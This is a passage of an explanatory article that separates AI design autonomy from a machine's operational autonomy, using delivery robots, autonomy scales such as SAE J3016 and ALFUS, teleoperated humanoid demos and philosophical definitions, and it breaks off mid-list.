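# Can AI design autonomous machines without human engineers, and what should "autonomy" mean?

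## The two claims and the stages of building a machine

An autonomous machine does its task by sensing and choosing for itself, with nobody steering it. Engineers have built such machines for decades, and some, such as robot vacuum cleaners, are household products. A newer idea is that artificial intelligence (AI) could design them without human engineers. Newspapers tend to say simply that AI designs a robot by itself.

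The wording goes back at least to October 2023, when engineers at Northwestern University announced a program that had designed a small walking robot in seconds. CBS News reported an AI that "can design a robot completely by itself" (*Artificial intelligence creates a robot from scratch in seconds at Northwestern University*). Scientific American wrote that AI could design "an autonomous robot in 30 seconds flat" (*AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs*). When the university showed a new family of robots in 2026, VICE described an AI inventing robots "on its own" (*Scientists Taught an AI to ‘Evolve’ Robots, Then Built the Weirdest Ones*), and a 24tv.ua headline called them fully created by AI (*Максимально странные*, "Extremely strange").

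Such a sentence contains two claims. The first is that the AI needed no people to arrive at the design. This is a claim about design autonomy, the extent to which an AI system turns a stated need into a buildable design without people supplying design decisions. The second, which most readers will take from the word "robot" and certainly from "autonomous", is that the machine needs no people to run it. This is a claim about operational autonomy, a machine's ability to do a stated task in stated conditions by its own sensing and choice, without human intervention.

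The 2023 robot shows how far the wording of both claims can exceed what happened. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Instant Evolution* (2023), the researchers supplied the goal by prompting the program to design a robot that could walk across a flat surface. The program worked out a body shape in simulation. The researchers then 3D-printed a mould of that shape, filled it with silicone and, as Scientific American reported, pumped air into small voids in the body to imitate muscles. The robot was about the size of a bar of soap and crept in a straight line.

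Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of machine:

| | People run it | It runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| People designed it | A bicycle | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| AI designed it | A bicycle with a frame that an AI program shaped | A walking robot with its own battery and computer, and a body plan from an AI program |

How much of a machine an AI designed does not determine how well the machine can run without a human operator, or vice versa. If a team of engineers and an AI produced identical design files for a robot vacuum cleaner, the cleaners built from them would behave the same way. If the engineers of a remote-controlled toy car replaced its handset with cameras and an onboard computer, the car would run itself, but its designers would be the same people as before. A bicycle whose frame an AI shaped without any help would still need a rider.

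Both questions also have answers between yes and no. The 2026 robots from Northwestern, called "legged metamachines", are the closest example in the news to the bottom right-hand cell. Each robot is made of ball-shaped modules that each have their own motor, battery and computer. Yet Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, credits the robots to a team of engineers who used an AI algorithm, and VICE reports that the algorithm recombined basic components such as limbs, motors and sensors. Whether that counts as AI designing a robot depends on how much of the design work one means.

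### The stages of a machine's life

The running example is a small delivery robot, a lidded box on wheels that takes a meal along the pavement from a restaurant to a customer. Such robots are in ordinary commercial use. Serve Robotics, an American operator, had roughly 2,050 of them in a network of 44 cities at the end of the first quarter of 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*).

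The team first states the need. NASA describes this step in its systems engineering handbook as finding out who the stakeholders are (everybody with an interest in the product) and how they intend to use it. For the delivery robot, the team would talk to restaurants, customers, the city that owns the pavement and the people who already walk on it. It would then write out scenarios such as a rainy Friday evening, a van parked across the kerb ramp, or a customer who does not come to the door.

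Next the team turns those wishes into measurable requirements. NASA asks for each one to be a complete sentence with a single "shall", and separates functional requirements (what the product must do) from performance requirements (how well it must do it). The handbook's example is the mechanism that tilts a rocket engine to steer. It starts with a general statement that the mechanism shall control the vehicle in two directions, then specifies that it shall tilt the engine by up to 9 degrees, give or take 0.1, at up to 5 degrees a second, with a force of 40,000 pounds. For the delivery robot, "carries food safely" might become "shall carry a load of 10 kilograms" and "shall stop within half a metre from walking speed".

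Reviewers then check, among other things, that each requirement on the list is feasible, does not repeat another, traces back to something a stakeholder wanted, and can be verified by testing the finished machine. A requirement that the machine "shall be pleasant to meet on the pavement" would fail the last check. NASA also warns teams against working from the written list alone, since designers who stop talking to the stakeholders may misread a requirement and build the machine to match their misreading.

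The two kinds of autonomy are connected at this stage, because much of a machine's operational autonomy is decided early in design, when the machine exists only on paper. NASA's list of inputs includes an allocation of functions between people and the system, which covers assembly, operation and maintenance. For the delivery robot, somebody has to decide whether it will cross a road on its own judgement or wait for a person's approval.

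In the concept stage, the team compares ways of meeting the requirements and picks one. It decides, for example, whether the robot will have four wheels or six, cameras or a laser scanner, and a charging dock or a battery that staff swap by hand. In detailed design, engineers settle everything the concept left open. They choose each motor, draw each bracket, lay out the wiring and circuit boards, write the software, and specify how much each dimension may vary, until a factory could make the robot from their files alone.

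Verification is the process of checking whether the product meets its written requirements. NASA allows four kinds of proof: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. An engineer might test the robot's braking distance on a wet slope, calculate its range from the battery's capacity, inspect its width with a tape measure, and demonstrate that a customer can open the lid. Validation is a separate check of whether the product does what people need in the place where they need it. A delivery robot could pass verification by meeting every written requirement and still fail validation because it spills the soup, if nobody had written a requirement about shaking. Teams carry out both checks repeatedly, on models and prototypes as well as the finished product, and return to an earlier stage when a check fails.

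In fabrication, the work passes from engineers to a larger workforce. Buyers order motors and batteries, toolmakers cut the moulds for the shell, and machine operators produce and measure the parts. In assembly, technicians join the parts, connect the wiring and load the software. NASA advises finding as many faults as possible at the lowest level of integration, in single parts or small groups of parts, before they are built into something larger. A dead motor takes a few minutes to deal with on the bench but can take an afternoon inside a closed chassis. The company that designs a robot doesn't have to do any of this work itself. A summary of company filings, edgar.tools' *Serve Robotics Inc. /DE/*, lists robot design and engineering among Serve's own operations and contract manufacturing and assembly among the work it outsources.

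Commissioning makes a finished machine ready for service in a particular place. For the delivery robot, staff calibrate the cameras, load a map of the district, and drive trial routes. They also confirm the operating domain, which is the set of conditions (streets, weather, speed, kinds of obstacle) in which the owner claims the machine works.

While the robot is in use, somebody loads the food, sends the robot off and deals with whatever it cannot handle. Serve's fleet has people in this role. The edgar.tools summary lists remote supervision among the company's services, and a copy of the company's annual report at CapEdge lists errors by human supervisors as a business risk. The robots also need maintenance, which Serve does from local depots. Mechanics replace worn tyres and batteries, cleaners wipe the lenses, and programmers send out software fixes.

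When headline writers credit an AI with designing a robot, they normally mean the concept and some part of the detailed design, which are two of the ten stages. An AI that replaced an engineering team would also have to write the requirements and carry out the verification. Most people who work on the stages from fabrication onwards are not designers.

### The tools of design

Engineers record a detailed design in CAD (computer-aided design) files, which describe the exact geometry of each part and how the parts fit together. A designer can draw a part on the screen or write it as code. In CadQuery, a code library for CAD, the bracket that holds a robot's lamp might take a few lines, which make a plate 60 millimetres long, 40 wide and 4 thick, then cut a hole near each end. Changing the 60 to 80 gives a longer bracket. Code suits AI systems that produce text, since they can write a shape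 as they write a sentence. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which AI systems designed small robots to cross obstacles. The AI picked most parts from a stock of standard bricks, gears and motors, and could write one custom part in CadQuery for the researchers to 3D-print.

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how a machine would move. At each of many very short time steps, it works out the forces on every part from gravity, the motors, friction and contact with the ground, then moves the parts accordingly. In the simulator that Nehme and colleagues used, each part had a mass, a collision shape and a model of its joints, each motor followed a curve relating its turning force to its speed, and each obstacle course had a digital copy. A design passed if it obeyed the building rules and the robot reached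 the goal in time and stayed upright there from each of three starts: one as planned, one a millimetre out of place and one 50 milliseconds late. Engineers can repeat a digital test without limit and without wasting material, as Gabiś (2026) notes in *Czy AI może stworzyć roboty na własną rękę?* ("Can AI create robots on its own?"), an article about a Harvard-led trial of AI systems.

A simulator contains only the physics that somebody has put into it, and some of that will be wrong. Nehme and colleagues initially based their simulator on public data about the parts. On the real courses, the tyres gripped the boards less than in the simulator, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes. One kind of connecting pin resisted a twist of 24.5 newton-millimetres in the simulator but only 4.5 in a bench test.

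Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. The phrase covers the physical differences themselves and also a number, the share of designs that pass in simulation and fail when somebody builds them. Nehme and colleagues write the number as a conditional probability:

$$\Delta = \Pr[\,Y = 0 \mid V = 1\,]$$

Here $V = 1$ means the design passed in simulation, and $Y = 0$ means the real robot failed. If 20 designs pass in simulation and 5 of the real robots fail, the gap is 25%. This figure excludes good designs that the simulator wrongly rejected, because nobody builds them.

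The gap causes particular trouble when a program does the designing. A program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best scorers will also keep those that score well because of an error in the simulator. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the top-scoring robots may be ones that climb slopes where real tyres would slip. Nehme and colleagues make this point about any simulator that nobody has checked against reality.

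The control program is the software that sends commands to the motors, and it comes in two basic forms. An open-loop program is a timetable. In RoboBuilder, each entry consists of a time, a motor and a speed level. For example, a program might set both wheels to half speed at second 0, turn the left wheel off at second 10 and return it to half speed at second 11. The delivery robot would roll forward, turn left and roll on. If a wheel spun on wet leaves at second 4, the robot would turn before it reached the right spot, and the program would continue without correcting the error.

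Under feedback control, sensors measure what is happening, and the program compares the measurement with the target and corrects the difference many times a second. Thermostats and the metamachines both work this way. 24tv.ua reports that the metamachines' controller has no view of the surroundings and relies on internal sensors such as gyroscopes, which measure rotation, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. When an obstacle slows a leg, the controller adapts the movement. A machine can move without anyone touching it under either form of control, but one that only follows a timetable does not sense or choose anything, so it is automated but not operationally autonomous as defined above.

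The last tool is the agent, a language model that works in a loop. A language model is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. If it is asked once to design a robot, a language model on its own gives one answer and cannot test whether the robot would fall over. An agent writes a command, a computer carries it out using other software, and the model receives the result before its next step.

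The RoboBuilder agents had a checker for the building rules, a simulator, and pictures and videos of the simulated runs. For example, an agent might submit a wheeled robot and get an error because two parts overlap. It would then move one of them, run the simulator, receive pictures of the robot tipping backwards on the ramp, place the battery lower and try again. In the basic task, it could run up to 30 simulations. Nehme and colleagues also extended this process to real robots, which people built and filmed. When a real robot failed on one of the two easier levels, the agent received the film and could correct both the design and its copy of the simulator.

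## Automation, teleoperation and autonomy in a working machine

A delivery robot can cross a street in several ways. Its program might turn the wheels for exactly six seconds. A person in an office might steer it with a joystick, or check its camera image and press a button to let it go. The robot might also track the traffic with its own sensors and pick a gap. These crossings could all look alike to a bystander, so engineers use separate terms for them.

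### The terms

Automation means that a machine carries out a predetermined procedure under predetermined conditions. The six-second crossing is an example. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes automated equipment as following rigid rules, with an operator handling whatever the rules don't cover. It describes an autonomous system as able to work out several courses of action and choose one.

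In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the machine's movements as they happen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology worked with military and industrial engineers in the 2000s to draw up a widely used vocabulary, the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*. It uses "remote control" only when the operator watches the machine directly, like a child with a toy car, and "teleoperation" when the operator relies on the machine's sensors. It also counts repeatedly assigning small goals, such as "go to the lamp post" and then "go to the kerb", as teleoperation. *Remote-control versus autonomy* describes a similar range, from continuous steering to pointing at a place on a map. The narrower meaning, control of the movements themselves, is more useful for judging a demonstration, because a robot that can reach the lamp post from a single command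 is already doing part of the task alone.

In remote assistance, a person at a distance answers a machine's queries or chooses among options while the machine keeps control of its movements. The office worker who presses the button is giving remote assistance, because the robot can still brake if it then detects a cyclist.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for one or more machines and checks their progress, while computers on the machines handle the moment-to-moment control. NIST describes a supervisor who can assign an operator to a robot that has a problem. If the operator cannot solve it, the robot goes to a mechanic. A fleet under supervisory control can therefore also use remote assistance and teleoperation.

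Operational autonomy is a machine's ability to run itself. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), similarly defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO allows for degrees of autonomy and requires a robot to have some degree of it. Its example of a "robotic device", a machine that uses robot technology but is not a robot, is a teleoperated manipulator arm.

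Neither ISO nor NIST requires an autonomous machine to choose its own purpose, and NIST refers to goals assigned by a human operator or another system. *Autonomy*, a Robotics Through Science Fiction web page drawing on a textbook by the roboticist Robin Murphy, distinguishes "computational autonomy", the capability to do a task independently, from the "political autonomy" of a machine that refuses orders. A delivery robot that doesn't choose its destination can still be fully autonomous in the engineering sense.

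NIST defines an "intervention" as an unanticipated human action that a task needs for completion, so a person's approval at every road crossing would not count if the company had planned for it. A safer, broader definition would include any human act during a task without which the task would have failed or stopped. Otherwise, a company could reduce its count of interventions to zero by planning them in advance. NIST partly closes this loophole by classing a machine as semi-autonomous if it needs human interaction between stretches of independent operation.

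### Goals, uncertainty and the open world

A machine may do a task without help only because nothing unexpected happens. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), the control engineer Panos Antsaklis accounts for this by defining autonomy relative to specified goals and uncertainties. A machine is autonomous if it can achieve all of those goals without outside help, whichever of those uncertainties arise. He points out that if an engineer had perfect knowledge of the machine and its surroundings, they could program every movement in advance.

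His examples are an airport train and a car. Both carry passengers, but the train runs on rails that nobody is likely to cross, so most of its uncertainty comes from passengers getting on and off. The car has to cope with other drivers, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather, which makes it much harder to design even if it never leaves its lane.

Antsaklis expresses the level of autonomy $L$ as a product:

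$$L = M_G \times M_U$$

$M_G$ measures the goals a system can achieve, and $M_U$ measures the uncertainties under which it can achieve them. Suppose two delivery robots complete the same deliveries and both score 6 for goals. One works only in dry weather and scores 2 for uncertainty, while the other also works in rain and scores 4. Multiplying the two scores gives levels of 12 for the first robot and 24 for the second.

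He also gives a version based on interventions. The more uncertainty a machine can handle, the less help it needs, so he sets the measure of needed interventions, $M_I$, to be the inverse of $M_U$. That gives:

$$M_I \times M_U = 1, \qquad L = \frac{M_G}{M_I}$$

A basic home thermostat needs somebody to change the setting at bedtime or when everyone leaves the house. A smart one with occupancy sensors can achieve the same comfort with fewer manual adjustments, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

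The formulas are useful for comparing two machines with the same goals, but the numbers are largely a matter of choice. Antsaklis writes that the measure of goals should reflect their importance, complexity and number, but there is no agreed unit for any of these. The inverse relation between help and uncertainty is also an assumption. A robot might handle a hundred kinds of obstacle and still need help every ten minutes because the one kind it can't handle is common on its route.

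*Automation and Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019) compares the two on four aspects: whether the machine generates plans or only executes them, whether its actions are deterministic, whether its model of the world is closed or open, and whether it works mainly with signals or with symbols. The contrast between closed and open worlds is the most useful for a machine that works in public. In a closed world, the programmer specifies everything that matters in advance and the program treats anything unlisted as absent, while an open-world program has to allow for things nobody listed.

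For example, a delivery robot's programmers might list pedestrians, prams, dogs and bins as possible obstacles. If two people then carry a mattress along the pavement, a closed-world program could label the mattress a wall and wait for ever. An open-world program might treat it as an unknown moving object and make room. Murphy presents the four aspects as a blend, so the same robot could be flexible about obstacles while following a fixed list of streets.

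### What the main scales measure

Because autonomy comes in degrees, engineers have devised many scales for it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published one of the oldest in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles. The National Academies reproduces a version that the American Bureau of Shipping uses for ships. In plain terms, the ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
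3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer acts on its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then reports what it did.
8. The computer acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and reports only if its program selects that.
10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

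The scale measures who makes a decision and how much the person learns about it. The step from 5 to 6 matters most in practice, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If its supervisor doesn't respond, a robot waiting to cross a road stays at the kerb at level 5 but crosses at level 6. The scale does not measure how difficult the decision is, so an automatic shop door that opens for anything that moves would score 10.

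The best-known scale for road vehicles is J3016, from the engineering association SAE International. Its levels depend on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the system works. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the person watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car also handles its own failures, for example by pulling over, and a Level 5 car can do all of this wherever a human could drive.

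J3016 calls the conditions in which a system works its "operational design domain", which means the same as the delivery robot's operating domain. The level does not depend on the size of the domain, except at Level 5, so a shuttle on one quiet campus road and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4. SAE discourages calling these vehicles "autonomous" because people use the word in too many senses.

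*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) proposed a scale for robots in general, from manual work and teleoperation to full autonomy. Each level assigns the sensing, planning and acting in a task to the person, the robot or both. In the seventh of the ten levels, "shared control with robot initiative", the robot does the whole task but can request help when it has difficulty. Antsaklis objects to defining autonomy by how a machine achieves its goals. For him, a machine that needs few sensors to do a job is no less autonomous than one that needs many.

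The NIST framework, known as ALFUS, has three axes. Human independence measures how far the machine can work without people, mission complexity measures how demanding the job is, and environmental complexity measures how difficult the surroundings are. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume II* (Huang and Messina, 2007) attaches metrics to each axis and discusses their use in manufacturing as well as military work. The vocabulary has outlasted many of the projects it was written for, and the June 2025 edition of SAE's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* still uses it.

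The simplest kind of scale measures the time between human interventions. No-Till Farmer, an agricultural magazine, describes a scale for field robots by Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell. At Level 1, a person stays within sight of the robot and typically intervenes every 5 minutes. The interval rises to about an hour at Level 2, up to 8 hours at Level 3 and up to 3 days at Level 4. At Level 5 it exceeds 3 days, and the robots also learn from experience and from one another.

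Farmers can use this scale to work out whether a robot will save them any labour. Its weakness is that the interval depends on the field as much as on the robot. The same machine might run all day between straight rows of maize but need help every twenty minutes in an orchard after a storm.

### One robot on all the scales

Suppose a delivery robot drives itself along the pavement, stops at every road, and waits for a person to approve the crossing. It reaches a road about every eight minutes. If it detects a fault, it moves out of the way and stops. Once a day it gets stuck, and a worker comes to free it.

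| Scale | What it measures | Where the robot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what the person learns | 8 on the pavement if staff can look up its actions, 5 at a road |
| SAE J3016 | Who drives, who takes over, and where | Comparable to Level 4 |
| Beer and colleagues | Who senses, plans and acts | 7 out of 10 |
| ALFUS | Human independence, mission complexity, environmental complexity | Moderate, low, fairly high |
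| Time between interventions | How long the robot works without help | Between 1 and 2 if approvals count, 4 if only rescues count |

J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, so its entry is an analogy. Even so, the company could correctly advertise Level 4 autonomy while a critic correctly complained that the robot needs a person every eight minutes.

The ratings can also move in opposite directions. If the company confined the robot to a single block with no roads to cross, staff would no longer have to approve anything. With the same software, the robot would score higher on the human independence axis of ALFUS and lower on the environmental complexity axis. It would no longer be rated 5 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, but it would still be comparable to Level 4 on the SAE scale.

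### Hard cases

The fly-ball governor kept steam engines at a steady speed. Two metal balls hung from arms on a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine ran faster, the balls swung outwards and a linkage reduced the steam supply. When the engine slowed, the balls dropped and the linkage increased the supply. Robotics Through Science Fiction calls the governor autonomous because it controlled the engine without human intervention. It would be automated rather than autonomous by the National Academies' account, because it cannot work out alternative courses of action.

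Most of the disagreement goes away once the task is specified. The governor responds to the engine's current state without help, so it meets ISO's test of autonomy for the task of holding a speed. It has hardly any choice in what it does, which puts it at the very bottom of the range. It does not make the whole engine autonomous, because someone still has to feed the engine coal.

A welding robot in a factory cage looks more advanced but may sense less. Clamps hold each car body in the same position, the fence keeps people out, and the arm repeats a programmed path. This is automation, even if the robot works for a week without help and so scores very high on the time-based scale. ISO calls such a machine an industrial robot, which it defines as automatically controlled, reprogrammable and intended for use in automation. If engineers add a camera that finds the seam and corrects the path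 when a panel is slightly crooked, the robot gains some operational autonomy within the cage.

A robot that replays a timed program does no sensing, so it is not autonomous under ISO's definition. Antsaklis's definition does not require sensors. The RoboBuilder robots ran on timed programs, but a design passed in simulation only if it also worked from a slightly misplaced start and from a slightly late one. A robot that passed could achieve its goal under those two uncertainties, which gives it a small degree of autonomy under Antsaklis's definition. On a cluttered pavement, the timed program would soon drive the robot into an obstacle, so it would not be autonomous under either definition.

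Some machines sense what a person does but have only prepared responses. *Does the Personality of Consumers Influence the Assessment of the Experience* describes an experiment in which a semi-humanoid robot called TIAGo was connected to an electronic game board. The robot's lines were mostly pre-programmed, but it responded differently depending on whether the participant moved the right token. It was autonomous at the small task of telling right moves from wrong ones, but could not have held an open-ended conversation.

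A self-driving car that stops behind a badly parked lorry may send a picture to a remote worker, who tells it which side to pass. Robotaxi companies routinely use such help. SAE classes it as remote assistance if the car still does the driving, and the help does not lower the car's level of automation. But under the definition of operational autonomy, the car did not complete the trip autonomously if it would have stayed behind the lorry without help. Robotics Through Science Fiction compares shared control to riding a horse. The rider sets the speed without telling the horse where to put each leg, and the horse may notice a snake before the rider does.

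Mobility Engineering's *Teleoperations Will Keep Humans in the AV Loop* reports that some jurisdictions require a human safety driver but don't specify whether a remote worker qualifies. It also reports that SAE was considering how teleoperation should affect its levels of driving automation.

### Humanoids with a person in control

In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person steers a robot while researchers observe how other people behave around it. *Does the Personality of Consumers Influence the Assessment of the Experience* distinguishes this setup from pre-programmed control and from a robot that reacts independently. The method is legitimate as long as nobody presents the results as evidence of what the robot can do alone.

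Public demonstrations of humanoids have caused more confusion. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. A person's hand was visible at the edge of the frame, moving in time with the robot's. Musk added that Optimus could not yet do the task autonomously.

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported that the robots could walk without external control but that people remotely controlled some of their other activities. In a video from the evening, a voice from one robot tells a guest that a human is assisting it. Many people who saw only short clips had assumed the robots were holding the conversations themselves.

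Another Optimus video, from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, shows the robot raising both hands to its head and falling over backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a headset. That is a reasonable guess, but the video alone is not enough to confirm it.

The robot company 1X was more open about NEO, its $20,000 household humanoid, when it started taking orders in October 2025. For a chore that NEO could not do on its own, the owner could schedule a session in which a 1X employee would steer the robot and see through its cameras. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, who tried NEO before the launch, did not see it do anything autonomously.

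These robots often combine autonomy with teleoperation. In a humanoid, for example, software may keep the legs balanced while an operator moves the arms to pour a drink. Under ISO's definitions, the autonomous balancing makes the machine a robot. If a person controlled every joint, it would be a robotic device.

A teleoperated demonstration still shows what the robot's body can do. If an operator can fold a shirt with the robot's hands, the fingers are dexterous enough and the motors strong enough for the job. The company can also record the operator's movements and use them to train software. But the demonstration gives no evidence that the robot can find the sleeve by itself.

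IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, gave an article on the problem the title *That Awesome Robot Demo Could Have a Human in the Loop*. That is a sensible assumption about any video in which the company does not say who is in control. A viewer can look for a few signs:

- The caption says "autonomous" about the particular task shown. Phrases such as "AI-powered" could refer only to the balance software.
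- The robot makes human gestures that have nothing to do with the task, such as scratching its head or adjusting glasses it isn't wearing.
- It chats fluently about things in the room, with a slight delay, in a voice that changes from one robot to another.
- The video cuts between steps or shows only one attempt.

None of these is conclusive. Software trained on human movements can reproduce human gestures, and a robot may pause because its program is slow. A live test is better. A visitor could move the cup just before the robot reaches for it, swap it for one the robot has not handled, and ask the company for a record of every command that came from a person. Cutting the radio link would be less informative, because some robots run their software on a distant computer.

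### Are levels worth having?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Robotics Through Science Fiction summarises the board's alternative, in which a buyer asks which functions the machine should take over instead of asking for "an autonomous plane". For example, the plane might handle navigation and flying, and alert the pilot when necessary, so that the pilot can concentrate on recognising targets.

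Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) made a broader criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. One myth they reject is that autonomy has a single dimension. A machine can be self-sufficient, meaning able to look after itself, without being self-directed, meaning allowed to make its own decisions. A planetary rover might be able to drive for a day unaided but have orders to wait for instructions from Earth after every ten metres. Another robot might have permission to go anywhere but get stuck on the first rock.

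*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviews research on people and robots and identifies six forms of autonomy, including operational autonomy and cognitive autonomy, which concerns how the robot expresses itself while it works. Kim and colleagues argue that blurring these forms makes some findings impossible to interpret. For example, an experimenter with only a single scale of autonomy cannot tell whether people hesitate to approach an "autonomous" robot because they dislike having less control over it or because they find its apparent intelligence threatening.

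Shipping organisations have moved some way towards rating functions separately. The UK code of practice quoted by the National Academies notes that functions aboard the same vessel may have different levels of control. The classification society Bureau Veritas goes further and splits each level into acquiring information, analysing it, having the authority to decide, and starting the action. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a 2025 review of robots that help people through social interaction, also examines autonomy function by function.

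Defenders of levels reply that such scales are useful in practice. Chowdhary, Soman and Driggs-Campbell, who devised the scale for farm robots, credit the SAE levels with helping researchers compare their work and giving policymakers a structure for rules, according to No-Till Farmer. A law requiring drivers to stay alert in a Level 2 car is much easier to write than one that refers to a forty-page profile of the car's functions. Drivers also need to be told briefly whether they can safely take their attention off the road.

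Both sides have a point, but about different uses of levels. The SAE levels work fairly well because they all describe the same task, driving, and because the difference between Levels 2 and 3 changes what a person in the car must do. A level is much less useful when it is the only evidence that a machine "runs itself", especially if the audience does not know which scale it comes from. An honest claim about the delivery robot would be longer: it carries meals up to 10 kilograms along mapped pavements in dry weather, needs a person's approval at every road, and needs a worker to free it about once a day.

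## What "autonomy" should mean for an AI designer

Anyone who watches a delivery robot's trip can check whether it made the trip alone. A design project is harder to judge, because people can help before it starts, by writing a simulator, and after it ends, by discarding the designs that don't work. Whether that help counts against autonomy depends on what "autonomous" means, and writers on AI and robots use the word in at least four ways.

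### Four meanings

Philosophers mostly use "autonomy" to mean choosing one's own goals or principles. In 1785 Immanuel Kant defined autonomy of the will as the characteristic "by which it is a law to itself". Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* explains why Kant thought morality required autonomy. Someone who helps others only because their suffering pains him does what duty requires by luck, since he might have felt nothing. A duty binds people whatever they feel or want, so Kant concluded that the principle behind it must come from the will itself.

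Modern philosophers also discuss personal autonomy, which covers all of life and not just morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation. Haselager's *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* applies the idea to robots and suggests that a creature's goals are its own because it has a body to keep stable. On that view, a robot delivering a meal has no reason of its own to do so, unlike a hungry fox looking for food.

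The best argument for this meaning, made by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, is that if every agent took its goals from another, the chain would never end. They reserve "autonomous" for agents that generate goals from their own motivations, as greed might lead someone to decide to rob a bank. Engineers who work to a client's brief still qualify because they took the job for their own reasons, but an AI that designs a robot on request does not, however good the robot is. This difference isn't visible in the design, and it doesn't help a client work out whether the project still needs engineers. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) also warn against confusing the technical term, which describes what a machine does, with the human one, which concerns how people ought to live and be treated.

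Engineers use "autonomy" to mean working without intervention toward a goal that someone else has set, as in the ISO and NIST definitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies this meaning to software, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Observers can test for autonomy in this sense without settling any question about minds. This meaning also fits how employers assign work. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, describes junior staff who fix a specified fault, more experienced staff who work out how to reach a given goal, and senior staff who decide which problems deserve attention. An AI that could work out how to reach a given goal might replace many engineers without choosing any goals itself.

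The engineering meaning of "autonomy" tends to cover only human help during the run, so it misses help given beforehand. A company could spend two years preparing a task until a simple program could finish it in a minute, and still truthfully report that nobody intervened.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). His lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), give the full form: X is autonomous from Y, in a certain context, for a certain goal. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add the resource the agent needs, and call the agent dependent if it relies on others for that resource. A teenager with a bicycle is autonomous from her parents for getting to school but not for paying the rent. Similarly, an AI might choose a gearbox without mechanical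 engineers but depend on them to find out whether the gearbox survives a winter.

This view explains why two people can disagree about whether the AI in the same project was autonomous, since one may be thinking of the engineers and the other of the technicians. It also accommodates the philosophical meaning, which Castelfranchi captures by distinguishing "executive" autonomy, in carrying out a goal, from "motivational" autonomy, in having goals of one's own. He considers the second the complete form. The danger is that a company could choose its terms so narrowly that almost any claim would be true.

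In the strictest sense, an autonomous AI designer needs no human labour at all, including that of miners, lorry drivers and power-station staff. This is the right sense for asking whether AI systems could carry on if people stopped helping them, because even a brilliant designer would stop without electricity. It is too strict as a test of design ability. Castelfranchi notes that any action relies on some outside process or agent, and *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on his work with Rosaria Conte, traces the limits of an agent's autonomy to such dependence.

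### A definition for design work

The relational view gives the most useful definition, provided that whoever makes a claim has to fill in all the terms:

*System S is autonomous from people P, for stage T, within limits D, over period t, with remaining human input h.*

For the delivery robot, a completed claim might look like this:

| Term | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The system, with its software tools | A language-model agent with a CAD library and a simulator |
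| P | The people whose design decisions it does not need | Mechanical engineers |
| T | The stage of the work | Detailed design of the chassis |
| D | The kinds of design covered | Wheeled robots under 40 kilograms, with motors from a catalogue |
| t | The period covered | From the approved requirements to the finished drawings |
| h | Everything that people still supply | The requirements, the simulator, and a choice between two finished designs |

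The claim is false if h includes a design decision that P made for stage T during period t. In this example, the claim stands if the client chose between the two finished designs, but if a mechanical engineer chose, the company has to add "except for the final choice".

The definition has to include the stage of the project because an AI can be much better at one stage than another. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open language model, rates how far AI could carry out each part of the team's own research and development. It puts running experiments and deploying the model at level 4 out of 5, but designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2.

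The period matters because a longer one usually includes more human work. If the company dates the start of the chassis project three years earlier, the period includes the work of the people who wrote the simulator. If it dates the end a month later, the period also includes the work of the technicians who build the prototype.

### What people supply

Eight kinds of human input can go into an AI's design:

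- The goal is what the machine is for and how well it must work.
- The search space is the range of designs that the system can propose. If a program can only vary the lengths of four legs, a person has already decided that the robot will have four legs.
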